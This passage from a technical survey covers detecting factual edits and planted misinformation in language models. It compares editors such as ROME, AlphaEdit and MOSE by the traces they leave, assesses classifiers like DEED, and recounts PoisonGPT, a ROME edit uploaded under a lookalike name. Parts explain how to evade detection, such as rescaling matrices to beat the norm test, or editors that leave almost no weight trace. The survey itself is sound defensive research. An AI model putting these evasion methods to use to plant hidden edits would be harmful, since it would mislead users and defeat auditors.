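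An examiner could probably notice a rise in norm only if it were about 5% or more, because the norms of adjacent layers in Qwen3-8B already differed by up to 5% after 1,000 batch-equivalent edits. Checking norms will therefore miss a single edit or a handful of edits. Gupta, Fang and colleagues could see the edited layers of GPT2-XL stand out after 100 edits, which fits this estimate. The largest singular value should rise noticeably after fewer edits, since one edit of 160σ would raise it from 120σ to 184σ in the noise model. However, training also makes this value vary from layer to layer.

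A large batch of edits can also escape detection, though not always completely. In Qwen3-8B, layer 4's norm was 4% lower than layer 5's after the first 1,000 batch-equivalent edits, but 12% higher after 10,000. Over the same edits, layer 8's norm went from 5% to 11% higher than layer 7's. Layers 4 and 8 therefore stood out, and only layers 5 to 7 would have been hard to pick out.

The ratio of average to root-mean-square entry may be the most useful of the three weight measures, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the matrix. In GPT-J it fell so far that the change would be noticeable without the base model. WeightWatcher's shuffle test, which looks for unusually large entries, should also flag such a matrix. But the measurements come from one layer of one model, which MEMIT had almost certainly ruined by then, so the ratio may be less informative about a model that still works.

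A publisher who expects the test can defeat the norm comparison. In Llama-style models, dividing W by ten and multiplying one of the MLP's two input matrices by ten leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The norm of W then looks normal or too small, and the input matrix looks too large unless the publisher makes similar changes in other layers. The third step of the test would still work, because the average length of the block's output stays the same.

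A positive result doesn't prove that somebody edited facts. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found the same growth when they repeatedly fine-tuned only selected layers, and some models may have an unusual layer from pretraining. These papers are about why editing fails rather than how to detect edits, so they don't report how often an unedited model would test positive. Before relying on the test, an examiner would have to measure that rate on many unedited models from the same family.

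## Editors that protect existing knowledge and the traces they leave

Long sequences of ROME or MEMIT edits eventually cause severe damage to a model, so researchers have designed editors that do less damage. As a side effect, these editors often leave fainter traces for an examiner without the base model, who relies on much of the same damage to find edits. An examiner who has the base model is affected much less, because the weight difference ΔW must still contain the change that makes the model give a new answer.

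### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT balances error on new facts against error on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this trade-off by restricting the update to directions that existing keys hardly use.

Let K₀ hold the existing keys as columns. If ΔW K₀ = 0, then (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer returns exactly what it did before for all of them. Row vectors x with xK₀ = 0 form the (left) null space of K₀, and every row of such an update lies in it. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A matrix with 100,000 columns is unwieldy, so they use K₀K₀ᵀ (C up to a constant), which has the same null space: if xK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying by xᵀ gives ‖xK₀‖² = 0. The editor then builds a projection matrix P in three steps:

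1. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each eigenvalue is the average squared size of ordinary keys along its eigenvector.
2. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01.
3. Put the remaining eigenvectors into a matrix Û as columns and compute P = ÛÛᵀ.

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies in the quiet directions and removes the rest. P doesn't depend on the facts to be edited, so the editor computes it once per layer.

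Eigenvalues estimated from real text are rarely exactly zero, so the method needs a cut-off, and the "null space" protects existing knowledge only approximately. If C is the average of kkᵀ, an update confined to these directions changes the layer's output on ordinary text by an average squared size of at most 0.01‖ΔW‖². Small updates therefore barely change existing outputs, but the limit rises with the square of the update's norm.

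To find the update, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + DP)K − V‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DP K_p‖²

over all matrices D, where K and V are as in MEMIT and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With ΔW = DP and R = V − WK, setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔW K − R)KᵀP + ΔW + ΔW K_pK_pᵀP = 0

and collecting the terms in ΔW gives

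ΔW = R KᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a single first edit, this reduces to r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²). Take the earlier example, with W the identity matrix, k = (1, 1) and r = (2, −1), but let C be diag(4, 0.001). Only the second axis is quiet enough to keep, so Pk = (0, 1) and

```
ΔW  =  |  2 |  x  | 0  0.5 |  =  | 0   1   |
       | -1 |                    | 0  -0.5 |
```

The edited layer returns (2, 0.5) for k, halfway to the target of (3, 0). For an ordinary key such as (2, 0), it still returns (2, 0).

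The singular value of a single-edit update is ‖r‖ · ‖Pk‖ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), which is at most half the length of r, whereas ROME's updates have no such limit. A single-edit update still has rank one, and an update for a batch of N facts still has rank at most N.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. For facts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was the more probable one in 89.5% of cases before editing but only 67.9% after AlphaEdit. The keys for these facts probably resemble the edited keys even in the directions where P allows edits.

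### Tracing and reversing AlphaEdit edits

EditScope, which reads the planted answer out of an edited matrix, almost always fails on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues found that it identified the right object in 1.9% of cases in GPT2-XL and 2.8% in Llama 3. On relations absent from its training data, it succeeded in fewer than 0.4% of cases in either model.

Their explanation is that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting, so the new object is less strongly present in the edited model. This probably means that the model's confidence in the new answer no longer spreads to other prompts. The model is still confident on the edited prompt itself, since KSTER, which identifies edited prompts by their unusually confident predictions, usually had the right AlphaEdit prompt among its top twenty on CounterFact. For any input q, a single AlphaEdit update adds the residual r multiplied by (Pk)ᵀq / (1 + ‖Pk‖²).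 This addition is small for ordinary inputs, which have very little in the directions that P keeps, and EditScope has to learn inputs that activate edits to many different subjects.

Reversal by dropping the largest SVD components still works to some extent, but only after removing a large part of each edited matrix. The table gives the number of components dropped, k, that restored the most original answers:

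| AlphaEdit edits | GPT2-XL, best k | Answers restored | Llama 3, best k | Answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 475 | 81% | 2,162 | 64% |
| 1,000 facts in one batch | 550 | 81% | 1,065 | 63% |
| 1,000 facts in ten batches | 465 | 81% | 1,165 | 62% |

Reversing an AlphaEdit edit of one fact meant deleting 30% of the 1,600 components in GPT2-XL's matrices and 53% of the 4,096 in Llama 3's. For ROME, deleting eleven and fifteen components, respectively, was enough for the best result. Youssef and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's projection keeps its edits out of the top components.

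The table also suggests that these reversals don't work by removing the edit. If the deleted components held the edited facts, reversing a thousand facts should take far more deletions than reversing one. In GPT2-XL it took about the same number, and in Llama 3 about half as many. Deleting so much of each matrix probably weakens the edited layers until other layers supply the answer.

The same edits are easy to trace when the base model is available, since KSTER then finds at least 95% of the subjects in a batch of 100 CounterFact edits.

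An examiner without the base model might be able to use AlphaEdit's own projection to detect its edits. At the lowest edited layer, the examiner can estimate C from the suspect checkpoint and compute P. Multiplying the suspect matrix by P keeps the whole AlphaEdit update but removes the matrix's effect in the busy directions, where training is most likely to have built large components. The update might then stand out in the SVD of the result, depending on how much structure training left in the quiet directions. Nobody seems to have measured that structure for this purpose.

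### How long the protection lasts

Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits, after which Llama 3 did about as well as before on six language tasks. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. They measured how often the new answer was more probable than the old one:

| CounterFact edits | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 3B |
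|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 98% | 69% | 48% |

A model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. GPT-J's recovery is surprising, because another 5,000 edits shouldn't repair a ruined model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact. The measurements at 5,000 edits are probably less reliable than those at 10,000, because the success rates they found on reworded prompts at 10,000 edits, 90% for GPT-J and 61% for Llama 3, are close to the 87% and 57% that Zhang and colleagues measured independently.

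The damage to Llama 3's general abilities is better established. After 10,000 edits, its score on the knowledge test MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. Suresh and Hariharan describe the decline as gradual, while Zhang and colleagues report a complete collapse after 8,000 edits. GPT-J declined less in both studies.

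Inserting facts one at a time damages a model more than inserting several at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make all 19,086 zsRE edits individually. After the last edit, only 22% of the edits worked in Llama 3, compared with 97% in Qwen2.5, so a limit found in one model is a poor guide to the limit in another.

Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the probabilities of individual answers matched the published ones. They found a fault in the released text-generation code, but fixing it helped only the unedited models. The samples in the original paper are fluent, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. If the editing is responsible, an examiner could spot such a model just by reading its output.

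AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2, where fewer than half of 2,000 CounterFact edits succeeded. Gemma-2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this normalisation breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that its update adds directly to the stream. A failed edit would still leave a low-rank ΔW, which an examiner could find by comparing the weights with the base model's.

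### Limits on the size of the update

Other designs protect the model by limiting how far an edit can change the matrix. Many can be combined with AlphaEdit or MEMIT, so an examiner may meet several in one checkpoint. The table lists their expected effects on the usual traces:

| Method | What it limits | Traces that weaken | What stays in ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | The number of weights changed | Norm | A dominant low-rank part |
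| PRUNE | The largest singular values of the total update | Norm, top singular values | The same rank and directions |
| ENCORE | The update's norm and the confidence of the new answer | Norm, overconfident output | Low rank |
| Norm anchoring | The length of the target value | Norm, top singular values | Low rank and the same row directions |
| REVIVE | Changes to W's leading directions | Norm, top singular values | Low rank, with part of each key missing |
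| UltraEdit | The scale of edits over a long stream | Probably norm | Low rank for each small batch |
| MOSE | Any change other than a rotation or reflection | Norm, singular values, row similarity | A change in at least two directions for a typical edit |

RECT compares each entry of the update with the weight it would change, keeps the entries with the largest relative change, and sets the rest to zero. Like rounding, this destroys the update's exact low rank, but an examiner should still be able to see its main direction. If RECT kept a random 40% of the entries of a ROME update to GPT-J, and no small group of entries dominated the update, the largest singular value would fall to 40% of its original size, and the next largest would be about 1% of that original size. The zeros are poor evidence of RECT because 16-bit storage also produces them.

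PRUNE comes from Ma and colleagues, who linked the damage from sequential editing to the condition number. It takes the SVD of the accumulated update ΔW and shrinks only the singular values that exceed σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix. Each such value σ becomes σ_max + log(σ/σ_max). If σ_max is 10 and the logarithm is natural, a value of 935 becomes 14.5. The singular vectors don't change, so the rows of ΔW span the same space and KSTER's search for the subjects should work as usual. PRUNE doesn't change a single edit whose singular value is below σ_max.

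RECT and PRUNE do little to delay a model's collapse when facts are edited one at a time. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3 collapsed after about 400 edits with either method, no later than it did with plain MEMIT.

ENCORE, from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, extends MEMIT's objective with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the update. The inverse in the formula becomes (C + KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An examiner can recover the span of the keys by the same algebra as for MEMIT, multiplying ΔW by C + λI instead of C. The examiner doesn't know λ, but could try several values and see which gives any candidates a score close to 1.

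ENCORE also stops optimising the target value once the new object is the model's most probable answer, instead of continuing until its probability is close to 1. EditScope and KSTER's prompt search both exploit overconfidence, so stopping early should weaken them, but it should not weaken KSTER's subject search.

### Limiting the length of the target value

Norm anchoring, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, acts before the editor computes its update. The editor first makes trial edits to the original model and records the typical length, τ, of their target values. It then rescales every later target value to this length without changing its direction.

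In the simplified case where C is the identity, each edit now changes the squared norm of W by (τ² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖², where v_old is the old value. As W grows, the old values get longer and each edit adds less, until the old values have norm τ on average. The norm of W can still rise at first, but it approaches a ceiling instead of growing exponentially.

With anchoring, AlphaEdit made more than 20,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 without collapsing, compared with about 4,000 without it. Comparing the norms of neighbouring layers would therefore reveal much less after a long sequence of edits. Anchoring makes little difference to a single edit. Across 1,000 separate edits, it left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and changed AlphaEdit's by one percentage point. Anchoring changes only the output side of the update, so the rows of ΔW carry the same information about the subject.

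### Keeping edits away from the leading directions

Zhang and colleagues designed REVIVE to protect the leading singular directions, which matter most to a model's general abilities. It takes any editor's update and removes every part that reads from the original matrix's leading input directions or writes to its leading output directions.

The protected components then survive exactly. The rest of the edited matrix is orthogonal to them in both its row and column spaces, so the SVD of the whole matrix consists of the old leading components plus those of the remainder. An edit can be among the largest components only if it grows larger than components from training. If it stays smaller, an examiner who drops the largest components to remove the edit will remove trained knowledge first.

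Filtering an update can't raise its rank, so an examiner with the base model still finds a low-rank difference. KSTER would need an adjustment for a MEMIT update, because the rows of ΔW are now combinations of the vectors C⁻¹k with their protected parts removed. The examiner should remove the same parts from each candidate's vector before comparing. The examiner can identify these parts from ΔW, because multiplying it by a protected input direction gives zero, apart from rounding.

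A long sequence of edits still leaves traces in the weights when REVIVE is used. During 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the Frobenius norm of layer 3 rose by 55% with REVIVE and about 200-fold without it. Most of the 55% increase came in the first 2,000 edits, and it should still be visible when the layer is compared with unedited ones. The average absolute weight also fell from 0.80 to 0.62 times the root-mean-square weight, so some of the growth is still concentrated in relatively few entries.

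### Normalising a long stream of edits

UltraEdit and StableEdit use normalisation to try to keep a long stream of edits stable. UltraEdit takes the hidden state and gradient for each new fact, rescales them using running averages over all edits so far, and solves a least-squares problem for the weight change, without searching for a target value. The running averages stop an edit from becoming larger merely because earlier edits have shifted the model's activations.

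Each step should still produce a change whose rank is at most the number of token positions used for the edit, so small batches would be visible in ΔW. Identifying the subject may be harder because UltraEdit doesn't require the subject's words to be marked. Its keys therefore don't have to come from the subject's last token, the position KSTER checks, and an examiner might have to compute keys for whole candidate prompts.

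Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested UltraEdit and AlphaEdit on streams of single edits. In Llama 3 on zsRE, 78% of UltraEdit's edits worked at the end, compared with 22% of AlphaEdit's. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit was much more reliable, with 97% of its edits working compared with 66% of UltraEdit's.

### Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix

All the editors so far add something to W. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply it instead. Their editor, MOSE, replaces W with QW, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, one that can rotate or reflect vectors but can't change their lengths or the angles between them. Since QᵀQ = I,

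(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW

The singular values of a matrix depend only on this product, so they stay the same after any number of edits, as do the Frobenius norm and the condition number.

MOSE chooses the Q that minimises

λ‖QWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖QWK − V‖²

where λ sets how strongly it protects the old outputs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution. MOSE computes

M = λ WK₀(WK₀)ᵀ + V(WK)ᵀ

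takes its SVD, M = AΣBᵀ, and sets Q = ABᵀ.

Return to the 2×2 identity matrix with k = (1, 1) and a target of (3, 0), and suppose that the first term of M is also the identity. Then M has rows (4, 3) and (0, 1), and Q is a rotation of 31 degrees:

```
Q  =  |  0.86  0.51 |      ΔW  =  Q - I  =  | -0.14   0.51 |
      | -0.51  0.86 |                       | -0.51  -0.14 |
```

The layer now returns (1.37, 0.34) for k. This is much closer to the target's direction than the old value (1, 1), but it has the same length because a rotation preserves length. Both singular values of the edited matrix are still 1, but the difference between the edited and original matrices has rank two, with both singular values equal to 0.53.

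For a larger matrix, ΔW = (Q − I)W. If the rows of W are linearly independent, this has the same rank as Q − I, which is the number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions that Q leaves unchanged. A rotation in a single plane therefore gives rank two. MOSE would produce such a rotation for one fact if the layer's ordinary outputs were equally large in every direction, because M would then differ from a multiple of the identity only in the plane of the old and new values. N facts would give a rank of up to 2N.

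Real outputs are larger in some directions than in others, which raises the rank. Choose axes along which the first term of M is diagonal, with entries s₁, s₂ and so on, and let f be the old value and r the residual. For a small edit, the entry of Q − I in row i and column j is approximately

(rᵢfⱼ − fᵢrⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The numerators form a matrix of rank two, but dividing each one by sᵢ + sⱼ can raise the rank to the full 4,096 in a model like Llama 3. The divisor varies smoothly, so a few directions should still hold most of the change. An examiner could see that the change is concentrated but couldn't count the edited facts by computing the rank.

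Comparing the edited matrix W′ with the base model's W is a better test. If W′ᵀW′ equals WᵀW up to rounding error but W′ differs from W, somebody has almost certainly multiplied W by an orthogonal matrix, since ordinary fine-tuning does not generally preserve WᵀW.

KSTER would probably fail in its published form, because the rows of ΔW are now combinations of W's own rows instead of edited keys. The columns may be more useful because, in the idealised case, they lie in the plane of the old and new values. An examiner could compute the old value Wk for each candidate subject and check how much of it lies in the span of the strongest columns. This method searches on the output side, unlike KSTER, and would need testing on real edits.

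Xu and colleagues report that MOSE retained about 96% of the models' general abilities and improved sequential editing performance by 12% over existing methods. MOSE leaves almost no evidence in the weights for an examiner who lacks the base model. The edit doesn't change norms or singular values, and the row-similarity test from Youssef and colleagues gives exactly the same result before and after it, because the test depends only on angles that Q preserves. The examiner would have to look for the edit in the model's activations or answers.

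## Detecting edited facts from hidden states and output probabilities

An examiner can also test one fact at a time, by giving the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and deciding whether its answer comes from pretraining or from an edit. This approach uses the model's hidden states and output probabilities, so it might still work on an edit that leaves the norms and singular values of the weight matrices unchanged.

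### Why edited answers are overconfident

Much of the signal that a fact has been edited comes from how editing methods search for the new value. ROME lowers the loss −log P, where P is the probability of the new answer. The loss is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 0.01 when P is 0.99, so the search can keep raising P long after the new answer becomes the most likely one.

In the work that introduced ENCORE, Gupta and colleagues compared the average probability of edited answers with that of facts the unedited models already knew. In the table, the first number for each editor is for the normal search. The second is with ENCORE's early stopping:

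| Model | Known facts | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.39 | 0.98 → 0.47 | 0.65 → 0.14 | 0.98 → 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | 0.49 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 0.77 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 0.33 |

EMMET enforces the new value exactly, so nearly all of the overconfidence reaches the output. MEMIT's looser fit makes its answers less extreme.

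Early stopping removes most of the gap in probability between edited and known answers for EMMET. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it usually reverses the gap, making edited answers less probable than known ones. People also have good reasons to use early stopping that are unrelated to avoiding detection. It cut the time per edit by 39% to 76%, and after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 it raised the success rate from 73% to 88%. A detector that looks for high confidence could therefore become less useful as editing methods improve.

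These are averages, and a model can assign a probability close to 1 to a famous fact without any editing. A fixed cut-off on the probability of the top answer would flag many such facts as edited, so researchers train classifiers on more detailed measurements.

### DEED

*Has this Fact been Edited?* calls the task of detecting knowledge edits DEED. The experiments used four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN) on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, with 1,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact in each setting. MALMEN works like MEND but is designed for large batches, and combines the changes for different facts by solving a least-squares problem.

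The classifier never sees the prompt that the editor used, only a reworded one. It takes two sets of measurements from the edited model:

- the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer
- the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token

It feeds these to AdaBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. The training set contained just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The test sets were also half edited and half unedited.

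The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged):

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

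On a balanced test set, flagging every fact as edited would score 66.7, so the lower scores in this table are poor. The classifier detects ROME edits very well and needs little training data. With ten training examples and only the output probabilities, it scored 94.5 on GPT-J and zsRE.

In a control test on the unedited models, the same classifier scored between 46 and 50 at separating the same two groups of facts, so the groups didn't differ in some obvious way before editing.

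However, the experiments included only successful edits, where the new answer was the model's top prediction for the reworded prompt. For MEMIT on GPT2-XL and zsRE, this left 324 of the 1,000 edits. The paper doesn't describe a similar filter for the unedited facts. The model may not have known many of those facts, since GPT-J answered only about a quarter of unrelated zsRE questions correctly before editing. If so, the classifier may partly be separating confident answers from uncertain ones, which is easier than separating edited facts from well-known ones.

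A harder test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" with "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the score fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact. The zsRE classifier still caught 91% of the edited facts, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 64% of the unedited ones.

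### Where the signal appears in the network

Editing a layer doesn't change the hidden states below it, so a classifier can't detect the edit from those states. *Has this Fact been Edited?* confirmed this by training a separate logistic regression on each layer. Performance rose above chance at the edited layers or shortly after, peaked in later layers, and dropped slightly at the last one. On CounterFact edits to GPT-J, using the second-to-last layer instead of the last raised the score from 85 to 90 for ROME and from 67 to 72 for MEMIT.

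The classifiers probably need so few examples because edits to different facts have similar effects, such as the exaggerated attention signal that Holmov and colleagues describe. A classifier that learned to recognise this signal in a few dozen edited facts could recognise it in others.

MEND and MALMEN mostly change the last few layers, so the edit's effect has fewer layers in which to grow. When the researchers projected the last layer's hidden states onto the direction that best separated edited from unedited facts, ROME edits separated clearly and MEMIT edits somewhat less so, while MEND and MALMEN edits stayed mixed with the unedited facts. Without the output probabilities, the classifier scored between 48 and 63 on MEND and MALMEN edits.

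The probabilities help more, but both editors make them harder to use. MALMEN raises the probability of edited answers only slightly, while MEND raises it a lot but also makes the model more confident about unedited facts. DEED has to find a difference between edited and unedited facts, whereas EditScope, which reads the planted answer out of an edited matrix, only has to find an answer that the edit strongly promotes. This may be why EditScope was almost perfect on MEND.

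For MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, dropping the hidden states from the classifier's input raised its F1 score from 59.4 to 76.5. This F1 score can mislead, because the classifier without hidden states caught 96% of the edited facts but also flagged about 55% of the unedited ones, given its precision of 63.5% on a balanced test set.

### Training on one model and testing on another

Someone inspecting a suspect model won't have known edits to train a classifier on, so *Has this Fact been Edited?* also tested training on edits to a related model. The classifier was trained on edits to GPT-J and GPT2-XL, then tested on edits to instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

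The classifier lost little accuracy. It scored between 91 and 95 on ROME edits and between 71 and 79 on MEMIT edits. The largest loss was about nine points, for MEMIT edits from zsRE in GPT-J. But this depended on the hidden states. With output probabilities alone, the score for ROME edits from zsRE in the tuned GPT2-XL fell to 73.4, from 92.3 when the classifier was trained and tested on the original model. Its recall was still 87%, but it flagged about half of the unedited facts. Instruction tuning can change a model's general confidence, which could make a threshold from the original model too low.

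The next test changed the dataset as well as the model. A classifier trained on CounterFact and tested on zsRE, or vice versa, scored 83 to 91 on ROME edits and 70 to 77 on MEMIT edits. For MALMEN edits, training on zsRE and testing on CounterFact gave only 25.9 in the GPT-J family and 6.8 in the GPT2-XL family, so almost nothing the classifier had learned transferred.

### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

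In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to identify the type of edit and so separate corrections from attacks, a task they call KETI. They mention five harmful types in their abstract, but the dataset has four: misinformation, offensive content, bias and harmful advice. It also includes benign factual updates and unedited examples, for a total of six categories and 1,432 examples.

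ROME and MEMIT need a named subject, which a biased statement or bad advice may not have. Li and colleagues instead used FT-M, which fine-tunes one MLP layer, UnKE, which edits a layer to store free text, and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook. They applied these methods to four models and tested eight classifiers. Five classifiers took the last layer's hidden state as input. The other three used BERT, a small language model, to process the prompt and answer, and two also used the token probabilities.

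Across Li and colleagues' 92 trials, the average F1 score was 0.745. Logistic regression was the best of the classifiers that used hidden states, scoring between 0.77 and 0.85, while AdaBoost scored only 0.50 to 0.65. Logistic regression might not have improved DEED much, though, because the two classifiers gave nearly the same results for both ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact edits to GPT-J when using only the last layer's hidden states. Logistic regression's advantage seems to appear when there are six categories instead of two.

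The BERT classifier that saw only the prompt and the answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, not far below the best results. It had no access to the model's probabilities or internal state, so it must have relied on the text's content. For example, a reader can often guess that a question about committing tax fraud belongs with harmful advice, whether or not anyone edited the answer.

Li and colleagues found only a weak link between a classifier's score and the editor's success rate, and concluded that failed edits also leave recognisable traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers respond to the content of the prompts, since the question about tax fraud looks the same whether or not the edit worked. The classifiers had the most difficulty recognising the "unedited" category, which they often misclassified as one of the edited types. KETI may therefore be useful for sorting edits that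 an examiner has already found, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier can find them.

### Edits made in the prompt

The operator of a service built on a language model can change the model's answers without changing its weights. With in-context editing, the operator puts a false statement and some demonstrations before the user's question. If the service hides the full prompt, the user sees only the answer.

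Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect such edits from the ten highest next-token probabilities. They trained a logistic regression on half of a balanced set of 4,000 CounterFact prompts and tested it on the other half:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 88.3% | 84.7% | 86.5 |
| GPT-J | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80.2% | 86.1% | 83.0 |

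The edited prompts contained a false statement and demonstrations, while the unedited prompts contained only the question. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise any prompt with context before the question. Many legitimate services add such context, for example by retrieving a relevant document. To show that the method detects tampering, Youssef and colleagues would also have to test it on prompts with truthful context.

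Edits to the weights can also be detected nearly as well from the top ten output probabilities as from the top 1,000. In DEED, using only ten lowered the F1 score by at most 1.5 points for ROME and 4.4 for MEMIT. Not every public interface provides ten. When Li and colleagues checked, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top twenty for each token, Grok returned the top eight, and Claude returned none.

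### When the examiner doesn't know the editor

DEED trains a separate classifier for each editor and assumes that the examiner knows which one the publisher used. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed the same approach with GPT2-XL in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark of malicious edits. They reported high accuracy for ROME and MEMIT edits and found that output probabilities were enough to detect in-context edits. But the classifiers didn't transfer well to editors missing from their training data.

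The probabilities that Gupta and colleagues measured may explain this. A classifier trained on EMMET edits to Llama 3 would learn that edited answers have a probability of about 0.99, but AlphaEdit with early stopping gives them an average probability of 0.33, which is below the average for known facts.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer between editors. They trained their two best classifiers on one editor and tested them on another. Of 144 precision, recall and F1 scores, 111 stayed above 60% of the classifier's score on the editor it was trained on. That threshold is low, since 60% of a good score of 0.8 is only 0.48. The results may also be better than those of Mao and colleagues because a harmful prompt has the same content whichever editor inserts it.

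An examiner could train a detector on several editors at once, but a new editor might still escape detection. The method from Baser and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs no training and doesn't require the examiner to know which editor was used.

### One edited fact among 10,000

All these test sets contain far more edited facts than an examiner would meet in practice. Suppose a model contains one edited fact and an examiner asks it about 10,000 facts, including that one. The classifier is right 95% of the time, on edited and unedited facts alike. It will probably flag the edited fact, but it will also flag 5% of the other 9,999, or about 500. A flagged fact has about a 1 in 530 chance of being the edited one.

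The same calculation works for DEED's own results, since precision and recall on a balanced test set determine the false-alarm rate:

| Classifier | Chance of catching the edit | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged fact is the edited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 95% | 500 | 0.19% |
| DEED, ROME edits, GPT-J, zsRE | 97% | 140 | 0.7% |
| DEED, MEMIT edits, GPT-J, CounterFact | 77% | 2,040 | 0.04% |

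Even the best classifier in the paper, with an F1 score of 98, would wrongly flag about 140 unedited facts for the examiner to check by hand. The 95% classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct. The published tests are too small to measure such a low rate, because none of DEED's test sets for edited models had more than 815 unedited facts.

The examiner could ask about each fact in two wordings and flag it only if both answers look edited. This would reduce the 500 false alarms to 25 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a model that assigns high probability to a famous fact in one wording is likely to do so in any other.

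The classifier's flags are much more reliable when the model has been heavily edited. If 1,000 of the 10,000 facts were edited, the 95% classifier would flag 950 of them and 450 unedited ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

### Getting a list of suspects

A short list of suspect facts would help just as much. If the list has twenty facts and one is edited, the 95% classifier produces 0.95 false alarms on average, so a flagged fact has about an even chance of being the edited one.

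An examiner looking for misinformation can first check the model's answers against a trusted reference and discard every question it answers correctly. If the model gets 9,000 of the 10,000 right, this leaves 1,000 questions to test and about 50 false alarms. A planted falsehood should still be among the 1,000 if the reference covers it and the question triggers the edit.

Examining the weights could shorten the list further. KSTER can identify the edited subjects when the base model is available, but an examiner who has the base model hardly needs a classifier. They can ask both models the same question and compare the answers.

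An examiner who doesn't have the base model might be able to use the tools from Youssef and colleagues to find the planted answer and the relation. If these were "Rome" and the locations of buildings, the examiner could then ask the suspect model where a few thousand buildings are and keep those it places in Rome. The list would include the Eiffel Tower, along with the Colosseum and the Pantheon.

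Every fact on such a list has the same answer, which was the harder case in DEED. For MEMIT edits from zsRE, DEED's classifier would flag about two-thirds of the genuine Roman buildings as edited, along with the tower. An atlas would work better in this example. The classifier would be more useful for obscure facts that no reference covers, but the examiner could not easily check its results for those facts.

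## Backdoors and misinformation planted by knowledge editing

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. Anyone who mistyped the name could have downloaded it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin announced what they had done. Their employer, Mithril Security, was developing a tool for proving where a model comes from, and an account in the AI Incident Database calls PoisonGPT a proof of concept and a promotional stunt.

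The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen is about toxic language, not the moon landing. Comparing the weights with those of the real GPT-J would have exposed a rank-one change in one matrix. Finding the subject would have been harder, because Huynh and Hardouin edited the phrase "first man who landed on the moon". The key therefore belongs to a description, which an examiner who ran KSTER with a list of names would have missed.

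### Misinformation and bias

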